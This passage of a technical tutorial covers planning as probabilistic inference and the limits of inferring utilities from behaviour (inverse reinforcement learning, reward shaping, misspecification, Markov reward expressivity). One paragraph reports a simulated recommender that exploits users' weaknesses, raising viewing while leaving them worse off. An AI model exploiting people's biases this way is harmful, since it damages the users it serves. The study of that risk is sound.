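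Because of the line that draws nextAction, she plans as if she will be as error-prone later as she is now. A modeller who thinks she plans as if she will never make a mistake can replace that line with one that picks the best next action. In the equations, this is a choice between two definitions of V, and it is easy to overlook. Other small changes to expectedUtility, such as discounting delayed rewards differently, produce agents that procrastinate.

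### Scoring the outcome instead of the action

A shorter version of Tom's program looks just as reasonable:

```
infer:
    restaurant = draw uniformly from [Italian, French]
    meal = draw from meals(restaurant)
    factor(α × utility(meal))
    return restaurant
```

This program scores the meal Tom gets in each run, so a restaurant's total weight is proportional to E[exp(αU)] instead of exp(α × E[U]). At α = 1, an Italian run with a spectacular meal gets a weight of e⁸, or about 2,981, one with a good meal gets e⁶, or about 403, and one with a bad meal gets almost 0. The average weight is about 838 for the Italian restaurant and 512 for the French one. Tom now picks the Italian restaurant with probability 0.62, although its expected utility is lower. A bad meal gives him 16 less utility than a good one, but it only lowers a run's weight from about 403 to almost 0.

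Raising α makes Tom's choices worse, although it should make them more reliable. Above about α = 0.35 he is more likely to choose the Italian restaurant. At α = 5 he goes there 80% of the time, whereas under the correct program he goes to the French restaurant 99.997% of the time. The probability of choosing Italian levels off at about 80% because at high α only spectacular meals affect the choice, and the Italian restaurant serves them four times as often as the French one.

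The error arises because the score applies to a whole run, and a run can score well through a good choice or good luck. Inference increases the probability of both. Among the Italian runs in the faulty program at α = 1, the probability of a spectacular meal rises from 20% to 71% and the probability of a bad meal falls almost to zero, as if Tom could influence the chef by choosing the restaurant.

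Sergey Levine's tutorial *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (2018) describes the general problem. Conditioning on success also conditions the world's random transitions, and the resulting agent may take extreme risks for any chance of a high reward. Suppose a lottery ticket has a one-in-a-million chance of a prize with utility 100, and the alternative is a lunch with utility 5. The ticket's expected utility is only 0.0001, but at α = 1 the faulty program buys it almost every time, because e¹⁰⁰ divided by a million is still far larger than e⁵. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) gives the same warning about treating a goal as an observed event.

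The problem disappears when outcomes are certain, because the expected utility of a certain outcome is just its utility. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) accordingly finds that the choice of inference method matters most when transitions are random. One common method, which looks for the single best sequence of actions, performs poorly in that case because a sequence fixed in advance cannot respond to what happens. Levine's remedy is to hold the transition probabilities at their true values and look for the policy whose runs come closest to the conditioned ones. For Tom's single choice, this recovers the ordinary softmax rule and the 89%.

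Some modellers use the outcome-scoring formula deliberately. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) discusses the quantity (1/λ) × ln E[exp(λR)], where R is the total reward and different values of λ represent different attitudes to risk. At λ = 1, the Italian restaurant is worth 6.7 to Tom and the French one 6.2, so we could describe him as a risk-lover who is choosing sensibly, unless his utilities came from the gambles of the von Neumann–Morgenstern method. Those utilities already include his attitude to risk, so the exponential would count it twice. The faulty program also uses α to set both how much Tom likes risk and how noisily he chooses, and there is no reason why one number should set both.

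Tolpin (2026), in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference*, proposes a program that draws a complete policy instead of one action at a time, and gives it a log-score equal to the policy's expected total reward. This agrees with softmax in a one-off choice, but the two can differ when a situation recurs. In one of Tolpin's examples, an agent can take a reward of 1 and stop, or wait and receive nothing. After waiting, it faces the same choice again with probability ρ, and otherwise the game ends. A policy of always waiting earns 0 and a policy of taking the reward earns 1, so Tolpin's agent waits with probability 1/(1 + e), or 27%, whatever ρ is. The log-sum-exp agent of the previous section also waits 27% of the time when ρ is 0, but 78% of the time when ρ is 0.9. The agent that averages over its own future noise waits about 46% of the time when ρ is 0.9. All three agents have the same utilities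 and the same α, so to specify a "softmax agent" fully, a modeller also has to say what the program draws and what it scores.

### How the computer finds the answer

The most direct way to run these programs is enumeration, which follows every possible execution and adds up the weights. The result is exact, but the number of executions grows quickly. An agent with four moves at each of ten steps has 4¹⁰, or about a million, possible routes. But a grid of 25 squares has only 250 combinations of square and steps left, so there are only 1,000 action values to compute. Caching these values, as in Bob's walk, turns the recursion into dynamic programming without the modeller having to write a separate algorithm.

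Caching is safe here because `agent` returns a distribution, which is the same on every call with the same inputs. Storing a random draw fixes its value for later calls, which is sometimes useful. Goodman, Gerstenberg and Tenenbaum, in *Probabilistic programs as a unifying language of thought*, give the example of a function that picks a person's eye colour at random. Without storage, Bob's eyes might be blue on one call and brown on the next, so the language Church has an operator, `mem`, that keeps the first answer for each person. Applied to the woman's chosen step at each corner, `mem` would make her repeat her choice whenever she came back to that corner. She would then follow one fixed policy for the whole walk, which is what Tolpin's program draws.

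When there are too many runs to list, the program has to approximate. *Practical optimal experiment design with probabilistic programs* (2016) lists the methods available in the language WebPPL, which include enumeration and three others. Markov chain Monte Carlo changes one run a little at a time and tends to keep changes that raise its weight. Sequential Monte Carlo advances many partial runs together, copying those with high weight and dropping the rest. Variational inference adjusts a simpler distribution until it is close to the one the modeller wants.

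Sampling can bring the outcome-scoring mistake back. Suppose Tom's program draws a few meals in each run and scores the run by their mean utility, instead of computing the restaurant's exact average. With one meal per run, this is the faulty program, and he picks the French restaurant 38% of the time. With ten meals he picks it 72% of the time, and with a hundred 87.5%, still short of the correct 89%. A lucky sample raises a run's weight by more than an equally unlucky one lowers it, so the restaurant with more variable meals is chosen too often. Tolpin's method compares policies on the same random events, so that differences in their scores reflect the policies rather than luck.

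### When the agent cannot see the state

An agent that can't see the state plans from its belief, and the program needs only one more function to keep that belief up to date:

```
updateBelief(belief, action, observation):
    infer:
        state = draw from belief
        next = draw from transition(state, action)
        seen = draw from observations(next, action)
        condition(seen = observation)
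        return next
```

This is Bayes' rule written as a program. Condition is the right operation here because the observation happened, whereas the good meal in Tom's faulty program was only a hope. FlipPy's tutorial uses the same planner as for ordinary MDPs, but passes it the updated belief instead of the state. To look ahead, the planner draws a possible true state from the belief, simulates what the agent would observe and updates the belief. The policy never receives the true state. If a programmer passed it in by accident, the agent would open the correct door without listening for the tiger.

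The amount of computation depends on how many different beliefs the agent can reach. In the tiger problem, ten rounds of listening can produce 1,024 sequences of roars, but the belief depends only on how many came from each side, so the cache needs just 11 entries for that round. Most problems don't simplify this much. Suppose the woman's town had ten restaurants, and she learned for certain whether each was open only by passing it. Each restaurant could be open, closed or unknown to her, so she could have any of 3¹⁰, or 59,049, beliefs at a single corner. With unreliable clues, she could have many more.

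### Two friends and a bar

In WebPPL, inference is an ordinary function, so a program can call it inside another inference. *Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, an online textbook, introduces this nesting in its chapter *Social cognition* with the example of a factory where one machine makes widgets and another, the tester, rejects the faulty ones. An observer who sees only the accepted widgets can infer how strict the tester is. If the tester is a person instead of a machine, the outer inference represents someone reasoning about another person's reasoning.

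In *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues, 2026), Zoe wants to meet Ali at a bar but doesn't know which one he will choose. Meeting him has a utility of 10 for her, and missing him 0. If there are two bars and Ali goes to the first 55% of the time, the first has an expected utility of 5.5 for Zoe and the second 4.5. At α = 1, she therefore goes to the first bar 73% of the time. Since she and Ali choose independently, they meet about 52% of the time.

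The correct program runs Ali's inference inside Zoe's, averages her utility over his possible choices and only then applies factor. A program that draws both bars in a single inference and adds 10 to the log-score whenever they match is wrong, although WebPPL runs it without an error. With these numbers, it returns a 99.995% chance that they meet and only a 55% chance that Zoe goes to the first bar, because it makes her choice follow his. This is the same mistake as Tom's, with Ali's choice in place of the chef's luck.

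*Theories of Mind as Languages of Thought for Thought about Thought*, by Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and Tenenbaum, contains an earlier version of the argument, in which Zoe wants to avoid Ali. The equivalent program gives Zoe and Ali no chance of meeting. Chandra and colleagues compare this to mind control, because Zoe's wish in effect determines where Ali goes, and report that experienced programmers often make this error.

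The nesting can go deeper. If Ali also values a meeting at 10 and predicts Zoe's choice as above, he goes to the first bar about 99% of the time. Two rounds of reasoning have amplified his slight preference for that bar, but the friends still meet only about 73% of the time, because Zoe's choice is no more certain than before. The modeller has to decide how many levels to include, and neither expected utility nor the programming language determines how many levels people use. Each level also multiplies the computation. Chandra and colleagues note that the general problem of planning under uncertainty about other agents' beliefs is PSPACE-hard, so it is at least as hard as any NP-complete problem.

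### From Church to memo

Before probabilistic programming languages existed, researchers usually wrote new inference code by hand for each model. *Church* (2012), first published in 2008, presented a language based on Lisp in which running a program draws a sample and a query draws a sample subject to a condition. General inference methods then worked for any program in the language. Goodman and colleagues state a theorem that the mathematical system underlying Church can represent every computable probability distribution.

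WebPPL, which Evans and colleagues use for their book, brought the same approach to a subset of JavaScript and runs in a web browser. The appendix to *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) explains that WebPPL rewrites each program so that the inference method can take control at every random choice and condition. FlipPy offers similar operations in Python. Gen is for modellers who want to design their own inference method. In January 2026, Becker, Huot and colleagues presented GenJAX, a version of Gen that runs many inference computations in parallel.

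Memo is a narrower language, which Chandra, Chen and colleagues (2025) present in *A Domain-Specific Probabilistic Programming Language for Reasoning about Reasoning*. They designed it to address complaints that programmers found reasoning about reasoning confusing in the older tools and that the models were slow. According to MIT's *memo Helps Researchers Model How Minds Think About Other Minds*, the project grew out of a conference lunch in June 2024, where researchers complained of models that took weeks to write and days to run.

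A memo program attaches every choice to a named agent. The statement "Ali chooses" draws one of his options with a probability the modeller specifies, and "Zoe thinks" contains her model of Ali. "Observes" updates what an agent believes, and "knows" gives an agent direct access to a fact. If Zoe's choice depends on Ali's actual bar and she cannot know it, memo reports an error instead of running the program.

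To run faster, memo turns enumeration into operations on large tables of numbers, which graphics processors can carry out in parallel. In teaching material from the COSMOS Summer School, a modeller names the axes of such a table and memo computes every cell. The calculation is also differentiable, so a modeller can fit parameters such as α by following the slope of the error. The memo project reports programs at least three times shorter than before and speedups of 3,000 times or more. It also describes a 15-line POMDP solver that runs as fast as a hand-optimised one of 200 lines.

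The 3,000-fold speedup comes from favourable cases, not an average, and it doesn't change how quickly the computation grows with the size of the model. If each additional yes-or-no unknown doubles the work, the speedup offsets between eleven and twelve of them. Memo also requires a finite list of possibilities, so the modeller must divide continuous quantities into steps and cut off infinite lists. The project recommends Gen or WebPPL for open-ended hypotheses such as programs of any length. For the small, deeply nested models common in psychology, these limits matter less than the time saved.

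### A language as a theory of mind

In their September 2026 paper, Chandra and colleagues argue that a language like memo can serve as a formal theory of mind as well as a tool. Psychologists use "theory of mind" for the understanding of beliefs and desires that people use to interpret others' behaviour. A computer model of how people interpret a student walking between food trucks contains part of that understanding, but also facts about walls and parking spaces. A model of a board game contains the rules of the game. They propose that the theory itself is what all these models share, and that we can formalise it as the programming language in which people could write them.

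On this view, a language expresses a theory through what it forbids. WebPPL can represent any agent, including a clairvoyant one, so it has no theory of mind in this sense. Memo rules out clairvoyance and mind control. Removing its "thinks" and "observes" statements gives a smaller language, memo-junior, in which no agent can hold a false belief. Chandra and colleagues offer memo-junior as a model of a typical three-year-old. In a well-known test, a child learns that a sweet box contains a pencil and has to predict what a friend who hasn't looked inside will expect to find. Three-year-olds usually answer "a pencil", and the closest model of the test that can be written in memo-junior gives the same answer. Young children do understand that another person's tastes can differ from their own, and memo-junior can represent this too.

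The proposal makes claims about theories of mind precise enough to compare, but there is still little evidence for it. Chandra and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that three-year-olds fail the test because they cannot represent false beliefs, and they removed the relevant statement to reproduce that failure. The match with children's understanding of tastes is slightly stronger evidence, because they did not remove the statement to produce it. They also note that "knows" appears 87 times in memo's 24 published example models, against 43 times for "thinks", and connect this with evidence that children understand knowledge before belief. However, how often programmers use a word seems to be weak evidence about how children develop.

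Memo also encodes more about who knows and controls what than about rationality. In the earlier paper Ali chooses a bar with probability proportional to 1 divided by its distance, and in the later one he follows a softmax rule on quality minus distance. Memo can express both rules. Someone could accept the whole argument and still reject softmax, or deny that people maximise expected utility at all. Chandra and colleagues present memo as one candidate among many and leave open whether things like hunger, personality and social groups belong to a theory of mind.

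### What the program leaves open

Every probabilistic program in this section could be written as equations, but a program must specify every step to run. The modeller therefore has to decide what the woman expects of her future self, or whether Zoe knows where Ali is. The modeller can also test a program on a case with a known answer, which is how the 99.995% chance of a meeting reveals the mistake in Zoe's program. To change one assumption, the modeller usually edits one line and can then see which predictions change.

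The modeller has to supply the utilities, the list of actions, the value of α and the depth of reasoning. Writing a person's choices as a program also doesn't show that their mind performs the same calculation, because two programs that calculate differently can return the same distribution. If the theorem about Church is right, every computable distribution of behaviour has some program that returns it.

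The modeller infers the woman's tastes from her walk by putting her program inside another inference, which draws utilities, runs the agent and conditions on the steps she took. Conditioning is sound here because the steps are real observations. But the inference covers only the utilities and kinds of agent that the modeller wrote into it, and it will return probabilities for them even if none describes her.

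## What actions reveal about utilities, and what they cannot reveal

Psychologists call the inference from actions back to utilities and beliefs inverse planning, and machine-learning researchers call the recovery of rewards from behaviour inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). Bayes' rule gives the probability of each possible explanation:

P(U, b, α | actions) ∝ P(U, b, α) × Π π(aᵢ | sᵢ, U, b, α)

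Here U is a utility function, b is what the agent believes and α is the noise parameter. The prior, P(U, b, α), is how plausible the observer found each combination before seeing any actions. The product contains one softmax probability for each action aᵢ that the agent took in a state sᵢ. If the agent learns something between actions, the observer updates b before computing the probability of the next one.

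Suppose Tom picks the Italian restaurant on two evenings running, and the observer gives equal priors to three hypotheses. Tom may have his original utilities of −10, 6 and 8 for a bad, a good and a spectacular meal. He may be a thrill-seeker with utilities of 0, 6 and 20, for whom the Italian restaurant has an expected utility of 7.6 and the French one 6.4. Or he may choose at random. With α = 1 for the first two hypotheses, the calculation is short:

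| Hypothesis | Chance of one Italian choice | Chance of two | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original utilities | 0.109 | 0.012 | 0.01 |
| Thrill-seeker | 0.769 | 0.591 | 0.69 |
| Random choice | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.29 |

Each posterior is the chance of two Italian choices divided by the sum of that column. Random choice keeps almost a third of the probability because two evenings are weak evidence. If Tom picks the Italian restaurant eight more times, the thrill-seeker's share rises to about 99%.

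That 99% depends on which hypotheses the observer considered. Suppose the observer had also considered a Tom with the original utilities who wrongly believes that the Italian restaurant has a new chef. He thinks this chef never serves a bad meal and serves a good one 80% of the time. This Tom expects a utility of 6.4 from the Italian restaurant and 5.3 from the French one, so he picks Italian 75% of the time. After two Italian evenings, the thrill-seeker has a posterior of 0.42 and the mistaken Tom 0.40. More Italian evenings would barely separate them, because the two hypotheses predict nearly the same choices. The observer could distinguish them better by telling Tom the truth about the chef and seeing whether he switches.

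Econometricians base their estimates on the same product of choice probabilities, though they usually look for the parameters that maximise it. Rawat and Rust describe identification as a problem for both fields. Utilities are identifiable if unlimited data would determine a unique utility function, and in general they are not. How much this matters depends on what the observer already knows about the agent and how the utilities will be used.

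### Different utilities, same behaviour

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, tried to characterise every reward function for which a given policy is optimal. They named degeneracy as a key issue, meaning that many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. In the simplest case, the reward is zero everywhere, which makes every policy optimal and so fits any behaviour. If an observer assumes only that the woman in the town acts optimally, her walk to the cafe doesn't rule out that she is indifferent between all outcomes.

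Softmax choice removes this particular difficulty. A softmax agent with zero utilities would choose at random, like the third Tom, and a long run of lopsided choices counts against that. But a large family of other utilities survives. Let Φ be any function that assigns a number to each state, and change the rewards as follows:

R₂(s, a, s′) = R₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is potential shaping. The agent gains γΦ(s′) on entering state s′ and loses Φ(s′) on leaving it one step later, so the two amounts cancel after discounting. Shaping therefore lowers the expected utility of every course of action from state s by exactly Φ(s), provided that Φ is zero wherever the walk ends. The differences between actions stay the same, and so do the optimal policy and the softmax policy.

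In the woman's town, we can put a flower stall two blocks east of the office and give it a potential of 4. Stepping onto that block now earns −1 + 4 = 3 instead of −1. Stepping from there into the cafe earns 5 instead of 9, and turning back earns −5 instead of −1. At the stall, a step east is now worth 5 in total and a step west 3, down from 9 and 7. The gap is still 2, so she turns back as often as before. Nobody watching her walk could tell whether she enjoys reaching the stall and hates leaving it, or doesn't care about flowers.

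Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the optimal policy. They also proved that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them by a positive number, can make a suboptimal policy look optimal unless we assume more about the environment.

One such assumption is that the transition probabilities are known and fixed. A reward that depends on where a step leads then affects choices only through its average. If Alice slips on 10% of her steps in the mud, she might be indifferent to slipping, or she might gain 9 from every slip and lose 1 from every firm step. Both rewards average to zero, so they lead to the same choices. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call changing a reward in this way S′-redistribution. They proved that two reward functions rank all policies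 in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling.

A softmax policy with a known α determines the rewards up to shaping and redistribution. As long as the environment stays the same, all the remaining reward functions rank every policy as the agent does, so the ambiguity is harmless.

### Changing the environment

Suppose roadworks divert anyone who steps east from the first block back to the office. The woman can no longer reach the cafe, so she goes for donuts. An observer who had settled on the flower-stall utilities, and recorded them as a number for each step in each place, would instead expect her to walk in circles until her lunch break runs out. A step east from the office has utility −1 and the diverted step still has utility 3, so each lap adds 2. The observer could avoid this mistake by attaching the potential to reaching and leaving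 the stall instead of to the steps, but could not tell from the original walks which to do.

Watching her during the roadworks settles the question. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, cite earlier work by Amin and Singh showing that an observer who sees the optimal policy under every possible set of transition probabilities can recover the rewards, except for their zero point and unit. For log-sum-exp agents in the standard infinite-horizon discounted problem, the observer needs to see behaviour in only two sufficiently different environments, or under two known discount factors, to determine the rewards up to an added constant.

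Noise in an agent's choices helps an observer infer its utilities. If the agent never errs, the observer can learn which action is better but not by how much, whereas the size of the gap can be inferred from a softmax agent's error rate. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which studies learners that observe an expert in several environments, excludes perfectly deterministic experts for this reason.

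All of these results take it for granted that the observer knows how the agent turns utilities into actions.

### When the planner is unknown

Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption. They define the planner, p, as the procedure that turns a reward function R into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The planner contains all of the agent's rationality, biases and limitations. To make the problem as easy as possible, they suppose that the observer knows the whole policy and can predict every action. The observer only has to split the policy into a planner and a reward function.

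Their first theorem is that any reward function is compatible with any policy. The one-line proof pairs any reward function R with a planner that ignores its input and always returns the policy π. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help identify R, because the planner can ignore its input there too.

Three degenerate pairs fit every policy:

- The indifferent planner returns π whatever the rewards are, and the reward is zero everywhere.
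- The greedy planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward, and the reward is 1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else.
- The anti-greedy planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, and the reward is −1 for whatever π does and 0 for everything else.

For the woman walking to the cafe, the first pair describes someone who wants nothing and walks east regardless. The second describes someone who loves each eastward step for its own sake. The third describes someone who hates every step she takes and always picks the action she hates most. Any sensible account of her also has an opposite that fits her walk equally well, because if planner p with reward R produces the walk, so does the planner that does the reverse of what p recommends, with reward −R.

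An assistant that wants to serve her then can't rule out doing badly by her true rewards. The regret of a policy is how much worse it does, by those rewards, than the best policy. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever policy the assistant follows, some reward function gives it at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have under any rewards. To see why, take the reward function R with the widest gap, M, between its best and worst policies. The assistant's regret is the gap between its policy and the best one under R, and the gap between its policy and R's worst one under −R. These two gaps add up to M, so at least one of them is M/2 or more. Since her behaviour is compatible with both R and −R, the assistant can't work out from it which of the two applies.

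In other areas of learning, a preference for simple hypotheses overcomes results of this kind. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points, and scientists sensibly prefer the smooth ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces an object, and prove that preferring simplicity doesn't help here. A short program can recover the policy from any compatible pair by applying the planner to the reward function. Another short program can build each of the degenerate pairs from the policy. So if the programming language expresses these operations briefly, each degenerate pair is at most a few instructions longer than the simplest compatible pair. The mirror image of a sensible pair is only two minus signs longer than the original.

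The theorem alone does not rule out that the woman's true planner and rewards are the shortest description of her behaviour. A simplicity prior would then favour them over the degenerate pairs, and even a difference of a few instructions could matter a lot, because each additional bit halves the prior. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore also argue that the sensible pair is considerably longer than the degenerate ones. It has to state the size of each bias, such as how much an irrelevant number raises the price a person will pay for chocolate and for wine. It must also record which choices were mistakes, which the policy does not do. Bob's breakfasts, for example, don't show whether he chose porridge by mistake or because of a passing taste. Armstrong and Mindermann present their claim about length as a conjecture, and support it with evidence that judgments of rationality differ between cultures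 and people, and even within one person.

All the compatible pairs predict the same actions, so the result does not affect forecasting, but it matters to anyone who wants to advise her, act for her or judge whether she has made a mistake.

### Replies to the theorem

The usual response is to restrict the planners. The calculation for Tom assumed softmax choice, and other researchers allow a few named biases and infer them together with the utilities. Fixing the planner rules out the degenerate pairs, but the inference then always returns an answer, even if the planner is wrong. Suppose someone rolls a die at every corner, stepping west on a six and east on any other number. A log-sum-exp model with α = 1 fits this perfectly, with a reward of ln(5/6) for each step east and ln(1/6) for each step west. The exponentials of the rewards add up to 1, so every state has a value of zero and the softmax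 rule returns the die's probabilities. The same construction works for any policy that gives every action some chance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) therefore distinguishes the reward implied by the model, which always exists, from the agent's own reward, which may differ.

Armstrong and Mindermann prefer to add what they call normative assumptions, which link behaviour to values and can't come from observation alone. People rely on such assumptions all the time. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (Gorman and Armstrong, 2022) gives an example: someone who is red in the face and shouting insults is probably angry, and this is not a good thing. Other assumptions rank a person's values, for instance by putting moral convictions above tastes in food. People broadly agree about what others want and when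 others are being foolish, which suggests that they share many of these assumptions. But Gorman and Armstrong think writing out the full list by hand would be prohibitively complex. People also disagree about some of the assumptions, and more data on behaviour won't settle those disagreements.

Knowledge of someone's biases can be used to exploit them. Gorman and Armstrong simulated a recommender that picks one of 1,000 videos each day. The chance that a user watches to the end depends on how well the video matches five of the user's preferences and five of the user's weaknesses. When the system knew both, users finished about 77% of its picks but were left worse off, with an average utility of about −2.4. When it always picked the video users would prefer, they finished only 46% but had an average utility of about +3. The simulation assumes that weaknesses affect viewing as strongly as preferences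 do, so these figures illustrate the risk without measuring its actual size.

Another option is to learn how to infer rewards from behaviour by using tasks where the rewards are known or where people can label them, as *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes. A researcher might pay people to reach a certain shop, see what mistakes they make on the way, and allow for the same mistakes when nobody is paying them. This replaces a guess about how people plan with data, but we must still assume that the payment is what people care about during the task and that they plan a trip to lunch the same way they plan a paid errand. Asking people what they want also requires an assumption. Their answer is another action, and it is evidence of what they want only if we assume that people usually know and say what they want.

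That assumption is reasonable in many settings, and so are many restrictions on planners. The theorem shows that an observer has to make some assumption of this sort, but not how much harm a slightly wrong one does.

### Which wrong assumptions do harm

Misspecification is a mismatch between the decision model that the observer assumes and the way the agent in fact decides. Skalse and Abate worked out which mismatches an observer with unlimited data can tolerate:

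| What the observer gets wrong | What the inferred rewards still get right |
|---|---|
| The value of α | The ranking of all policies |
| The form of the noise, if every action has some chance and the best is always the likeliest | Which policies are optimal |
| The discount factor or the transition probabilities | Nothing for certain |
| Anything, if the observer assumes a perfect optimiser | Nothing for certain |

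The top row holds for softmax and log-sum-exp observers. A wrong α only rescales the rewards (see the earlier discussion of units). The second row applies to an observer who assumes that the agent chooses by softmax but values later choices as if it will always take the best action. Suppose the woman takes the best step 90% of the time at every position, however much is at stake. A softmax observer with α = 1 infers a gap of ln 9, or about 2.2, between east and west everywhere. The true gaps are 4 at the office and 2 at the next two corners. The observer correctly concludes that east is best at each position, but estimates the loss from setting off in the wrong direction at little more than half its real size. The inferred rewards are therefore enough to choose her best route, but not to compare two flawed routes reliably.

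The second row doesn't cover an agent that usually takes the wrong action, as a habitual procrastinator might. It doesn't cover log-sum-exp observers either, because a log-sum-exp agent may itself favour an inferior action that leads to more options.

The third row is surprising. In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that any error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities removes the guarantee, but they presumed that small errors would have small effects. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that the effects can be large. It measures the distance between reward functions on a scale where 0 means the same ranking of policies, 1 means the opposite ranking, and values near 0.5 are typical of unrelated rewards. For the standard models, even an arbitrarily small error in the discount factor or the transition probabilities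 makes it impossible to guarantee a distance below 0.5.

The cause is reward shaping, which can leave an agent's choices unchanged at one discount factor but change them at another. Suppose an agent can go from A to C directly or through B. Whatever the original rewards are, we add 0.90x to the reward for the step from A to B and subtract x from the reward for the step from B to C. With a discount factor of 0.90, these changes cancel, so an observer who assumes that factor can't tell the original rewards from the altered ones. With a factor of 0.91, the changes make the route through B worse by 0.01x. If x is 1,000, the route loses 10, which reverses the agent's choice if that route was previously better by less than 10.

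The same paper shows that small errors in the observed policy can do similar harm. If French food is worth 0.01 more to Tom than Italian, he picks it 50.25% of the time at α = 1, and if it is worth 0.01 less, 49.75%. The two Toms have opposite preferences, and telling them apart reliably would take tens of thousands of dinners. Confusing them matters little here, since either Tom loses only 0.01 by eating the food he likes less. However, Skalse and Abate prove that the problem remains even if small rewards are excluded, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel through shaping and leave only a small part that affects choice.

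These theorems concern worst cases, which look odd because few people gain 900 from one step of a journey and lose 1,000 on the next. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that restricting the possible rewards might avoid the problem, provided that the true rewards are still allowed. For instance, if only one transition in the environment earns anything, the discount factor doesn't affect which policy is best, so an error in it does no harm in that respect. An observer with a strong prior for a few moderate, stable utilities is therefore in a better position than the theorems suggest. But the observer's conclusions then depend heavily on that prior, and the observer should check whether they change with the assumed discount factor.

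*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reaches a more favourable result, but under a more favourable assumption about the expert. If the expert is slightly mistaken about the goal, but in every environment acts as a log-sum-exp agent with some nearby reward function would, the learned rewards transfer to new environments about as well as the expert's own behaviour does. This assumption allows for an expert who misjudges the task a little or is noisier than the observer thinks, but it excludes errors that no nearby reward function can explain, including many of the biases that psychologists study.

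### Goals that no Markov reward expresses

Some goals can't be expressed by any reward function on the states and actions of a given MDP. Suppose someone has one drink in the morning and another in the afternoon, and wants one tea and one coffee in either order. The states are morning and afternoon, and each has two actions, tea and coffee. The total reward for tea then coffee plus the total for coffee then tea equals the total for tea twice plus the total for coffee twice, because both sums contain the same four rewards. So the two orders with one of each drink can't both have a higher total than tea twice and coffee twice, as the goal requires.

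This is a version of an example from *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* by Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021). In the original, an agent should take different actions in two states, and any rewards that make both acceptable policies optimal also make the two unacceptable ones optimal. Another of their examples is the instruction to keep moving in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. They prove that Markov rewards cannot express some goals of each of three types: sets of acceptable policies, rankings of policies and rankings of trajectories.

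Goals that no Markov reward can express aren't rare. Abel and colleagues drew sets of acceptable policies at random in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting they tried, some of these sets could not be expressed by a Markov reward. The share that could be expressed fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. They also give a polynomial-time algorithm that decides whether a Markov reward can express a given goal in a given environment, and finds one if it can.

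*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) identifies exactly what a goal must satisfy to be expressed as a reward. The goal is given as preferences over whole histories and gambles between them. If these preferences obey the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, each history has a utility, and the reward for a step can be defined as the change in that utility. This reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, exists if and only if the preferences also satisfy a fifth axiom. This axiom requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the preference between them by some factor γ(t) between 0 and 1. The utility of a history that begins with t is then r(t) + γ(t) × (the utility of the rest). Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) had derived related axioms in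 *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*. Bowling and colleagues generalise two of them and provide a computer-checked proof of their own theorem.

The preferences over drinks violate the fifth axiom. The person prefers coffee in the afternoon after a morning tea, but tea after a morning coffee. The morning drink reverses the preference between the afternoons, which a factor of zero or more cannot do. Enlarging the afternoon state to record the morning's drink solves this, because a Markov reward can then favour the other drink. Enlarging the state also works for some attitudes to risk, such as that of a gambler who wants a steady total and so would choose a low second prize after a high first one.

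A larger state doesn't repair violations of the other four axioms. Suppose a delivery firm wants the fastest plan whose average emissions stay under a cap. Plan A has a speed of 1 and is exactly at the cap, while plan B has a speed of 3 but exceeds the cap by 1, so the firm prefers A. Plan C has a speed of 0 and is 1 below the cap. A half-and-half mixture of B and C meets the cap exactly and has an average speed of 1.5, while the same mixture of A and C has an average speed of 0.5, so the firm prefers the mixture with B. This reversal breaks the independence axiom, so no single reward function represents the firm's goal.

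One way to avoid this problem is to use several rewards at once. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, proves that for any set of deterministic policies, there is a vector of rewards that characterises it. For the drinks, we could count teas and coffees separately and require at least one of each. Bowling and colleagues point out that this extra expressiveness comes from giving up at least one of the axioms. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that keeping the axioms rules out any goal that involves values too different to compare or trade off. For example, someone torn between justice and mercy may not be indifferent between them, yet have no rate at which they would trade one for the other.

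Bowling and colleagues add that their theorem concerns goals, so experiments in which people choose irrationally don't refute it. They are right, but this makes the theorem hard to apply to people, because we mostly infer people's goals from their choices. If someone's choices violate an axiom, their goal may violate it too, or they may be planning badly.

### When "maximises some utility" has content

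Expected-utility models are often criticised as trivial. The degenerate pairs and the die-roller support this objection. Without limits on the utilities, the states or the planner, the claim that someone maximises some utility rules out no behaviour.

Each restriction the modeller adds rules out some behaviour. If the modeller fixes the state as the time of day alone, for example, the model cannot explain a drinker whose afternoon choice depends on what happened that morning. Requiring the same rewards in several environments rules out more. Abel and colleagues prove that a goal can have a suitable reward function in each of several environments but no single reward function that suits them all.

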